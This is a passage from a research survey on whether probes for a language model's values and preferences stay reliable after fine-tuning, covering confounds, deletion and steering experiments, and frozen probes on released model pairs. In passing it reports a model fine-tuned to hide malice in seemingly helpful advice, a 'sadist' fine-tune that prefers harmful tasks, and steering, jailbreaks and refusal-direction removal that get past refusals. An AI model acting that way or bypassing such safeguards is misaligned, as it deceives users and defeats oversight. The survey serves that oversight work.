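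Erasing sentiment from a value probe to avoid detecting false changes could therefore also remove some of the value. Suppose emotional tone accounts for half of the variance in a model's utilities. A probe without access to tone can then reach a correlation of at most 0.71 with those utilities, and if fine-tuning changes only the half due to tone, the probe will miss the change. It is safer to keep probes with and without sentiment erased and check whether they show different effects of fine-tuning.

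### Familiarity and token statistics

Fine-tuning on texts about an outcome makes the model more familiar with that outcome, whether or not the texts praise it. Familiarity is therefore a confounder that will often differ between the original and fine-tuned models. None of the familiarity experiments described here involved value probes. The closest evidence comes from probes for truth, probes for known names, and models that rate text.

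In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. But true statements tend to resemble text the model has seen, so a truth probe might partly measure this resemblance. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests this by making statements progressively less like pretraining text, as measured by perplexity, and checking how well probes can still separate true from false. It concludes that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to pretraining text.

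Other properties of the text also affect probe scores. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that the scores of an earlier truth probe correlated with sentence length and word frequency. In their own experiments, they placed an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters before a statement. This often changed the probes' scores, even though neither addition affects whether the statement is true.

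*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measures how much of a familiarity signal comes from the look of a name. It tested Polish language models on familiar names, unfamiliar real names and invented names. A probe separated familiar names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. It also separated unfamiliar real names from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91, although neither kind was supposed to be familiar to the models. Some of the signal may therefore reflect how plausible a name looks, though the models may also have been faintly familiar with the real ones. Researchers could not have noticed this with only familiar and invented names.

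Familiarity can also affect behaviour. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that moving Gemma-4-12B's activations along a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate from 0.24 to 1.00 in one test and lowered it from 0.73 to 0.00 in another. A model that refuses fewer questions about familiar things may also choose tasks about them more often. Familiarity would then be one of the reasons for its preferences, and a value probe should respond to it.

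Exposure to a name also affects pairwise comparisons, which supply the labels for value probes. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared popularity judgements by OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, with how often that corpus mentions each entity. The judgements followed these counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia, especially when the model compared entities in pairs. However, the study tested judgements of popularity rather than preference, and frequent mention is reasonable evidence of popularity.

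Reward models come closest to a value probe. They are language models trained to score replies, usually with one linear output added to the final activation. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined the scores ten reward models gave to single words. When prompted for the best thing, all ten models scored more common words higher. This could be because positive words are more common in English. After an adjustment for sentiment, the effect remained significant in only two models. But when the models were prompted for the worst thing, the adjustment raised the number with a significant effect from seven to eight. The paper compares the pattern to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, where people come to like what they see often, and suggests that it carries over from the pretrained model.

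The direction of a familiarity effect is hard to predict. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared models' ratings of repeated and new statements in simulated social media. Repetition raised Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings by about 1.01 points and its importance ratings by even more. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised truth ratings by only 0.10 and lowered the other ratings. Researchers therefore can't take a familiarity correction from one model and apply it to another. The repetition in this study also occurred within a prompt, and repetition during fine-tuning may work differently.

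*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares claims about well-known fictional entities with claims about newly invented ones. Neither kind is true or false of the real world, so familiarity varies while truth does not. Researchers could adapt this design to value probes by choosing pairs of outcomes with equal utilities, one widely discussed and one obscure. If the probe scores the widely discussed outcomes higher on average, its scores partly reflect familiarity.

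### A worked example

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on thousands of neutral reports about a city that builds a tram network, and then ask whether the model values this outcome more than before. They use a frozen probe whose score is

s = V + 0.4F,

where V is the model's valuation of the outcome and F its familiarity, both in standard units. The weight of 0.4 could have arisen because the better-liked outcomes in the fitting set were also better known. The table shows what happens after neutral reports, and what would happen if the reports praised or criticised the trams enough to change the valuation by half a unit.

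| | Valuation V | Familiarity F | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| After neutral reports | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| After favourable reports | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| After critical reports | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The neutral reports raise the score by 0.8 without changing the valuation, which is a false change. The critical reports raise the score by 0.3 even though they lower the valuation by 0.5. Comparing each fine-tuned model's score with the original's would therefore suggest that all three sets of reports made the model like trams more.

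The neutral version is a better reference point. Relative to it, the favourable reports raise the score by 0.5 and the critical ones lower it by 0.5, which matches the changes in valuation. This works only if the three sets of reports make the outcome equally familiar, so they should match in number, length and vocabulary as far as possible. Outcomes that none of the reports mention can't replace the neutral version because they don't become more familiar, though they would reveal an offset that affects all scores.

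The neutral version also doesn't control for sentiment. The favourable reports may teach the model to associate trams with cheerful language, and the probe may respond to that association. To test this, the researchers could train another version on cheerful reports that praise something other than the trams, such as the weather on opening day. They could also describe the tram network in words that never occur in the reports. This should shrink a rise caused by familiar phrases, but not one caused by familiarity with the idea itself.

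## Intervention experiments: information that is decodable but unused

Even a probe that responds only to preference may be reading information that does not affect the model's choices. Researchers test whether it uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Useless properties that remain readable

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then tested whether probes could still recover that property. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models answer. The comparison models were of the same kinds and had the same number of training pairs, but in mixed tenses.

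The probes, which were small neural networks, then had to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. For one model, the probe was 82.9% accurate when the model had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% accurate when the model had been trained on the past tense alone. Across four models and three properties, making the property useless for the model's task lowered probe accuracy by less than 3 points.

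Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. A fine-tuned language model also inherits information from its earlier training, so a probe can succeed on it for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning.

A probe can even decode a property that was random noise throughout training. In an artificial task, models judged whether two strings began with the same letter, while the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance. It did worse on models with smaller activations, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains the result.

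### Amnesic probing

These experiments made a property useless by design. For an existing model, researchers have to find out what it uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT by removing a property from its activations and measuring how well it still predicted words:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the probe uses disappear.
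3. Fit a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the reduced activations to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, since any large deletion does some damage. In the test below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its predictions were correct about 94% of the time before any directions were removed.

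| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily detect where phrases began, but removing this information from the last layer did no harm. Removing part of speech did far more damage than the random control. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage as removing grammatical relations.

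Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (p = 0.87). With so few properties, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship, so the individual cases are better evidence than the correlation.

The average effect of removing a property can hide large differences between cases. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Similarly, a model could use a value direction when choosing between creative tasks but not when one task is harmful, so a study of preferences should report the effects for each type of pair.

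Later layers can also restore information deleted from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it may also remove features correlated with the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore advise caution in drawing causal conclusions.

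### Removing a single direction

Many later studies remove only the direction of a single probe. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, did so in a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its internal state. Probes detected violations of the Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy. Removing the probes' directions affected the solutions no more than removing random directions. But setting one of the model's two internal states to zero at every step lowered its per-cell accuracy by 19.3 points.

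The model may use the information about violations even if removing the probe's direction doesn't change its behaviour. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why with an example. Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers y perfectly. The model's behaviour stays the same if it uses the second copy, even though it depends on y, and changes if it uses the first, even though y is still available. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can do without y in either case.

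Jiang found this redundancy in small models trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe fitted after the deletion came within 0.02 of the original accuracy (on a scale where chance is 0).

Removing many directions reversed the conclusion. On two of the tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was deleted. Repeating the procedure until probes failed, or until 100 directions were gone, reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

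One run does provide evidence that the model didn't use the information. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe had 51.4% accuracy, barely above chance, and the model solved the task as well as before. But the information could have survived in a nonlinear form.

Complete removal is harder in larger models. In two pretrained models with 768-dimensional activations, Jiang deleted up to 256 directions, but probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On the odd-or-even task, the models still lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance, compared with less than 3% after deletion of random subspaces. The deleted directions therefore mattered, though some of the damage may come from correlated features.

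### Steering with a preference probe

Deletion tests whether a model needs some information, while steering tests whether its behavior changes when the information changes. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma as it chose between two tasks. At layer 23, they added the preference probe's direction to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. They scaled the edit to a fraction of the average activation length.

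At a strength of 6%, the model chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. These figures come from 150 pairs of tasks, each shown in both orders, and exclude replies in which the model made no choice. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. Gilg and colleagues chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

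Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down worked much better than steering it up, probably because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly.

The direction also affects whether Gemma refuses requests. In a separate test at layer 25, steering by +5% raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while steering by −5% made it refuse some harmless ones. Steering could therefore change some choices that involve a harmful task by making Gemma more or less ready to refuse. This explanation is less natural for pairs of harmless tasks, where steering both tasks also controlled the choice.

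The same kind of steering had little effect on Qwen. The probe predicted utilities slightly better than the one at Gemma's steering layer (r = 0.946 against 0.874), but the largest change in the probability of choosing the steered task was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Much stronger edits, up to twice the average activation's length, changed this probability by only 0.05 to 0.17. The pilot used ten pairs and six layers, so it cannot distinguish a weak effect from none, but it is evidence against an effect as large as Gemma's.

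One possible explanation is that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Gilg and colleagues cite work suggesting that steering along a single direction is less effective in such models. So Qwen may use the preference information in a way this edit did not affect.

### Several directions predict preference

Even on Gemma, the steering direction is only one of several mutually orthogonal directions that predict preferences on familiar kinds of task. Gilg and colleagues found the others by repeatedly removing each probe's direction from recorded activations and fitting a new probe to the remainder. Only the original direction did well on topics left out of training, so the later probes seem to have relied largely on features specific to the training topics. The second probe, however, did track the preferences of characters that Gemma played,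 with a median r of 0.55 against 0.58 for the original.

Removing the original direction while Gemma was choosing left its usual choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to about 96% unchanged.

The later probes show that much of the preference information remains after the deletion, so the experiment does not show that Gemma can do without it. It is puzzling that deleting random directions had a stronger effect. More of the activation may have lain along those directions, which would make deleting one a larger edit. Jiang controls for this by using random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

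Steering and deletion can therefore give opposite results without contradicting each other. Gemma's later layers respond strongly to the direction, but when it is deleted, other directions carry enough information for the model to make the same choice.

### Readable in one place and used in another

The layer where a probe works best is often a poor place to intervene. On Gemma, steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 and best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

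Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, shows in more detail which activations affect the model's choice. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in reverse order and copied the activation at the end-of-turn token into the original run. If that activation carries the choice of the first or second position, the model should switch tasks. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices in layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 onwards. Probes could still decode preference in those late layers, but the model had already used the token's information by then.

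Part of the information in the token was about position rather than preference for a particular task. When both tasks in the receiving prompt differed from those in the source, patching still reversed about 31% of choices, compared with about 84% for the original tasks.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what probes could decode and what affected the answer in an image model they had trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a location is unimportant.

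Jiang found a similar mismatch between layers in a 160-million-parameter language model that tracked nested brackets. The probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points on average. The drop varied widely between training runs.

The choice of layer can also create an apparent difference between two models. In a small model that Jiang tested, two neighbouring layers tied for the best probe accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction removed 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance at one layer and none at the other. If a researcher intervened at the layer where deletion had an effect in the original model and at the other layer in the fine-tuned one, it would look as if the model had stopped using the information.

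### When an intervention has no effect

An intervention can fail because the model doesn't use the information, but also because the edit was too small, came too late or left another copy of the information intact. The rest of the model may also compensate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite research in which later parts of a language model partly made up for deleted components, by amounts that varied with the input. They also note that permanent damage to one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing only temporarily.

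A positive control can rule out some of these explanations. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five models to name the emotion in speech recordings. The models were right 47% of the time on average, while probes on the activations that produced their answers were right 75% of the time.

For each test, they took two recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. They copied part of the activation from one recording into the run for the other:

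- Copying the four directions that directly set the scores of the four possible answers changed 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more answers than copying random directions did.
- Copying four other directions, which they had chosen because probes could read emotion from them, changed at most 2.1 points more answers than the random control.
- Copying the whole activation confirmed that an edit at this layer could change the answers.

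This is better evidence of non-use than a failed edit alone, because the whole-activation test shows that the method can work at that layer. The evidence applies only to the chosen directions, since the models may use emotion information spread over more directions.

Counting changed answers can also miss small effects. In one model, editing the other directions at an earlier layer moved the answer scores towards the copied emotion, but rarely far enough to change the answer. A study of preferences should therefore record the probabilities of both answers as well as the final choice.

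Successful interventions can also mislead. Jiang cites work in which an edit changed a model's output through a normally inactive pathway. Strong steering may likewise push activations beyond their usual range and trigger a response that isn't involved in the model's ordinary choices.

### Fine-tuning can change use without changing decodability

Fine-tuning can stop a model from using something it still contains. In an early example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method, to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. The training barely changed the vectors they had identified in the model's weights as promoting toxic words, but it shifted the model's activations so that these vectors were triggered less. When Lee and colleagues made the vectors easier to trigger again, the toxic output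 returned.

Later work supports the idea that training bypasses toxicity, but not this account of how it does so. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) examined four models and attributed only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect to the toxic neurons. The rest came from small shifts across many other neurons. An intervention on a single direction could easily miss a change spread so widely.

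Both studies examined how the model produces toxic text rather than whether a probe's accuracy stayed constant. But a frozen preference probe's scores would stay the same if fine-tuning changed only the layers above the one it reads.

A model can also fail to use decodable information because of its output matrix. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared stages in the original training of Pythia, a family of open models. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early version preferred "is" to "are". When they applied the finished model's output matrix to the early version's final activation, the preference switched to "are". The activation already contained the information needed to prefer "are", but the early version's output matrix failed to express it.

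A researcher could do the same after fine-tuning by applying the original output matrix to the fine-tuned model's final activations. If the old choices return, the change in the output matrix was necessary for the new ones. If fine-tuning didn't change that matrix, as with many low-rank adapters, the swap has no effect and the cause lies in an earlier layer.

Decodability can also rise without any effect on choices. Suppose the probe reads a noisy copy of the utility, and no later step uses that copy. If the utility has variance 1 and the noise has variance v, the probe's correlation with the utility is 1/√(1 + v). If fine-tuning reduces v from 0.32 to 0.11, the correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.95. The model appears to encode its preferences more strongly, but every choice stays the same.

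### An intervention to run on both models

A suitable test changes only the probe's scores, keeps them within their normal range and works in the same way on both models. One way to do this is to exchange the scores of two competing tasks, which combines the steering of Gilg and colleagues with the copying method of Peng and Nuchged:

1. Show the model tasks A and B, and average the probe's score over each task's tokens at one layer. Call the averages s_A and s_B.
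2. Add (s_B − s_A)·w/‖w‖² to the activation of every token in A, and subtract it from every token in B. This exchanges the two average scores and changes nothing at right angles to w.
3. Record the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), before and after the exchange. Repeat with the tasks in the opposite order.
4. Repeat the test with random directions and edits of the same length. As a positive control, copy the end-of-turn activation from a prompt that shows the tasks in reverse order.

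Suppose the log-odds are β(s_A − s_B) + g, where β measures how strongly the choice depends on the probe's score and g covers everything else. The exchange reverses the sign of the first term, so β is the fall in log-odds divided by 2(s_A − s_B). In the example below, the scores differ by 1 in both models.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A before the exchange | 77% | 77% |
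| Log-odds before the exchange | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Log-odds after the exchange | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Chooses A after the exchange | 40% | 73% |
| β | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The two models make the same choices and give the same probe scores, but the fine-tuned model hardly uses this direction any more. Real models will not follow the formula exactly, so β should be an average over many pairs, reported separately for each type of task.

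Log-odds also avoid a ceiling effect. An edit that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but it raises 95% only to 99%. If fine-tuning had only made the model's choices more consistent, comparing percentages would make the fine-tuned model seem harder to steer.

The researcher should run this test over the same range of layers in both models, first with the frozen probe and then with a refitted one. If only the refitted direction affects the fine-tuned model's choices, the model probably still uses preference information but along a different direction. If neither direction has an effect while the positive control works, the model may have stopped using the information or may have spread it over more directions.

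Removing a whole subspace can help distinguish these last two explanations. The researcher would delete the same number of directions from each model, compare the damage with the damage from deleting random subspaces, and then fit a new probe to measure the remaining information. If the new probe still predicts the utilities, unchanged choices are not evidence that the model has stopped using the utilities.

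## Observations of released model pairs: does the old probe still work?

Developers often release both a language model and later versions trained from it. Researchers can fit a probe on the original and test whether it still works on a later version, without training a language model themselves. These pairs show the effects of real training, but the two models usually differ in many ways, so a probe could fail for several reasons.

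### Early evidence from BERT

The first comparisons used BERT, which researchers typically fine-tuned for one language task at a time. In these comparisons, researchers refitted the probe on each version of the model, so they did not test whether the old probe's weights still worked after fine-tuning.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and parsing sentences. They then probed for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech. Most probe scores fell, but by no more than 2.9 points out of 100. The largest gain was 4.35 points, for recognising types of phrase after fine-tuning on parsing. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed moved scores by about 0.7 points, so many of the changes could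 be noise. Probes on a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than probes on the pretrained model.

Merchant and colleagues were surprised that so much grammatical information remained, because earlier work had found that fine-tuned models often ignore grammar and rely on shortcuts such as shared words. They concluded that the information was still available but might not affect the model's answers.

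They also found that activations changed a lot for sentences like those in the fine-tuning data and much less for other text. A value probe's result can therefore depend on the choice of test tasks. If developers train a model on political questions and a researcher tests a frozen probe on maths problems, the probe may succeed only because the training hardly affected those activations.

In some cases probe accuracy rose by more than noise would explain. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Afterwards, linear probes in the upper layers were 3.4 to 5.4 points better at detecting sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, which suggests that the models had learned more about word order.

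But these probes use only the first token's activation, which the fine-tuned models also use to produce their answers. When the probes used the average activation of all tokens, the gains shrank to between 0.7 and 1.7 points. Even after fine-tuning, first-token probes were not significantly more accurate than probes that used the original models' averaged activations. Fine-tuning may therefore have gathered existing information in one token instead of adding new knowledge. Value probes also tend to use a single token, near the end of the prompt, so a refitted value probe could improve for the same reason.

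Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, divided activations into non-overlapping groups that each contained only one label. In the smallest BERT, parts of speech required 3,936 such groups before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, yet probe accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. The probe was a small neural network, which can separate labels even when the activations are arranged in a complicated way. A linear probe might have gained more accuracy from the simpler arrangement, even if the activations contained no new information.

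In larger models, fine-tuning pushed the representations of different labels further apart but largely preserved their relative positions. It also made the representations of training and test examples less alike. In the most extreme case, a task about the meaning of prepositions, the correlation between label distances in the two sets fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Accuracy on that task also fell slightly. Zhou and Srikumar only conjecture that the divergence and the drop in accuracy are connected, but the divergence is a good reason not to test a value probe on tasks from the fine-tuning data.

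Even refitted probes are hard to interpret after modern preference training, because their accuracy can drop both in a model that still works well and in one that has broken down. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models with six methods and used probes to identify the preferred answer in pairs from a public dataset. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to separate, PPO and SimPO made little difference, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in two of the three models. In one of those two, Llama-3.2-3B, the version trained with DPO still scored 6.45 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 6.33 for the original, while the version trained with ORPO fell to 2.12.

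The probes in this study also used each pair of answers twice, with opposite signs. The same design leaked test data into training in Kirin's first version, so the accuracies can be trusted only if both copies of each pair were kept together in either the training set or the test set.

### Harm probes on eight successors

Tsatsos tested frozen probes directly, using four original models and two successors of each. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the original to imitate about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model. The other was the chat version from the original's developer. Tsatsos fitted a probe for unsafe requests on each original and applied it unchanged to both successors. All models received the same plain text without a chat template, so the tokens were identical.

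The table shows the results on XSTest, the collection of safe and unsafe prompts with similar vocabulary. Rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, which run from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Original model | AUROC on the original | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
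| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

Only the gain of 0.027 is distinguishable from zero. The probes kept similar accuracy, but the confidence intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, so Tsatsos did not rule out a loss. On a second set of prompts, from sources not used to train the probes, the changes were also small, between −0.015 and +0.053.

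New probes trained on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the frozen ones in all eight cases. The successors were easier to probe than the original models, and the frozen probes captured only part of that improvement. Whether a frozen probe seems to have gotten worse on the successor therefore depends on whether a researcher compares its score there with its score on the original model or with the new probe's score.

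To test whether the rotation was related to safety, Tsatsos constructed 38 control directions in the same way from unrelated labels. Thirty-five of the labels came from dividing the eight groups of prompt types into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three were based on a prompt's length, whether its first word is "How", and whether any later word has a capital letter.

Distillation rotated the safety direction more than any of the 35 group-based directions in three of the four model families and less than any of them in the fourth, but the margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° is therefore normal for this kind of training and isn't evidence that distillation changed how the models represent harm in particular. A researcher who finds that a value direction has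 rotated needs to compare its rotation with that of other directions, such as those for task topics.

The probes' scores were less stable than their rankings of prompts. At the default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUROC for separating these prompts from toxic ones changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, which suggests that an offset raised the scores of both benign and toxic prompts.

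Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same originals by reinforcement learning alone. The frozen probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But the cosine similarity between the original and trained models' activations on the same prompt averaged at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos excluded the reinforcement-learning models because their activations had changed too little to test whether the probes would still work after a larger change. Studies of value probes should report the same cosine so that readers can judge how much a successful transfer means.

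Labels for harm stay valid after fine-tuning, but if a model's preferences change, a perfect value probe should stop agreeing with the old utilities. Tsatsos's results therefore show that a probe's old weights can still work after heavy training, but not that a value probe would detect a change in preferences.

### Refused answers and repurposed features

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used the models' own answers as labels. They asked three base models for numbers such as an occupation's average rate of substance abuse, although many of these questions have no reliable answer and the models' chat versions often refuse them. They fitted probes to predict the base models' numbers from activations on a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the occupation, country or person. They then applied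 the probes to the chat versions and compared the scores with answers obtained using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals.

For many attributes of countries and occupations, the frozen probes predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models. The frozen probes often failed for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases, probes trained on the chat models also failed, so these failures do not show that fine-tuning moved or removed anything.

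The successes are also ambiguous. If both versions of a model give higher numbers to poorly paid occupations, a probe that detects pay will transfer well even if it doesn't detect the refused attribute. The correlation between the base model's answers and the chat model's would be a useful baseline, just as the correlation between old and new utilities is for value probes.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also used a jailbreak to have the chat models compare entities in pairs. For two attributes of occupations, the rankings from these comparisons correlated at more than 0.7 with the scores of probes trained on the chat model. They conclude that the models actively use the information, but only an intervention on the activations could show this.

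Even if a direction survives fine-tuning, the model may start using it in different contexts. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Drift* using sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models and applied them to the chat versions.

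The dictionaries still worked, though less well. Replacing ordinary text with chat conversations raised the share of variance they left unexplained by about 5%, while replacing the base model with the chat model added only 2–3%. Researchers who change the prompt format along with the model could therefore attribute to fine-tuning an effect that comes mostly from the text.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens for which the two models' activations differed most. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that training mostly changes when existing features become active instead of creating new ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that raw activations remain highly aligned after substantial fine-tuning, but it also catalogues individual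 features that the training disrupted. Two models' activations can therefore be very similar overall even when particular features have changed what they respond to.

The clearest example concerns refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features appeared in both lists. They then built a refusal direction from each list. Removing the chat model's direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base model's direction from the same activations reduced it only to about 70%.

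Some of the difference may arise because they read the chat model at the end of its template and the base model, which has no template, at a line break. But the experiment illustrates a risk for frozen value probes. After fine-tuning, the probe's direction may still affect the model's behaviour but respond to different tasks than before.

### Characters trained into Llama

Gilg and colleagues tested value probes on eleven published versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter to have a character, such as sarcastic, remorseful or poetic. They collected every model's choices among 1,000 tasks, fitted a probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the best of five layers for each version, the probe predicted that version's utilities better than the original model's utilities did in all eleven cases. All the models received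 the same text, so the probe could not have been detecting the character from a prompt.

Choosing the layer separately for each version gives the probe an advantage, but probably a small one. With 1,000 tasks, a correlation near 0.25 has a sampling error of about 0.03. If the five layers were equally good and had independent errors, picking the best would raise the correlation by about 0.035 on average. An increase that size could change the result of a close comparison, but it's too small to explain the largest gap.

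The gap was largest for a version trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice. Its utilities correlated with the original model's at −0.14, but the frozen probe's scores correlated with the new utilities at 0.25. This could happen even if the probe's scores had not changed. But if those scores correlated at 0.8 with the old utilities, their errors would have to correlate at about 0.61 with the part of the new utilities that the old ones do not predict. This is unlikely, so the training probably did move the activations along the probe's direction in a way that matched the new preferences. Applying the probe to the original model's activations and comparing those scores with the new utilities would show whether it did.

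A frozen probe can beat the baseline and still mostly reflect the old preferences. Gilg and colleagues observed this in Gemma when they fitted probes while it was prompted to play one character and applied them while it played another. On average, the probes' scores correlated at 0.67 with the first character's preferences and 0.43 with the second's.

Fitting the probe on several characters made it generalize better to new ones. With the total held at 2,000 training tasks, its average correlation on characters left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four. Before fine-tuning, a researcher could prompt the original model to play several characters and fit one probe on all of them. Whether such a probe would also work better after the weights change is untested.

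The same experiments give another reason to distrust comparisons of direction. Probes for different characters worked on one another's characters, even though their weights were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.09.

### The Qwen sadist

The result on Qwen-3.5-122B was very different. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,485 examples, half of them replies from a sadistic character and half bad medical or financial advice. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of the relevant pairs and rarely refused. Its topic preferences roughly reversed, with harmful requests near the top and maths at the bottom.

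They fitted one probe on the default assistant and another on the sadist, then exchanged them on 1,207 tasks for which they had both sets of utilities:

| | Default assistant's activations and utilities | Sadist's activations and utilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe fitted on the assistant** | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| **Probe fitted on the sadist** | +0.05 | 0.71 |

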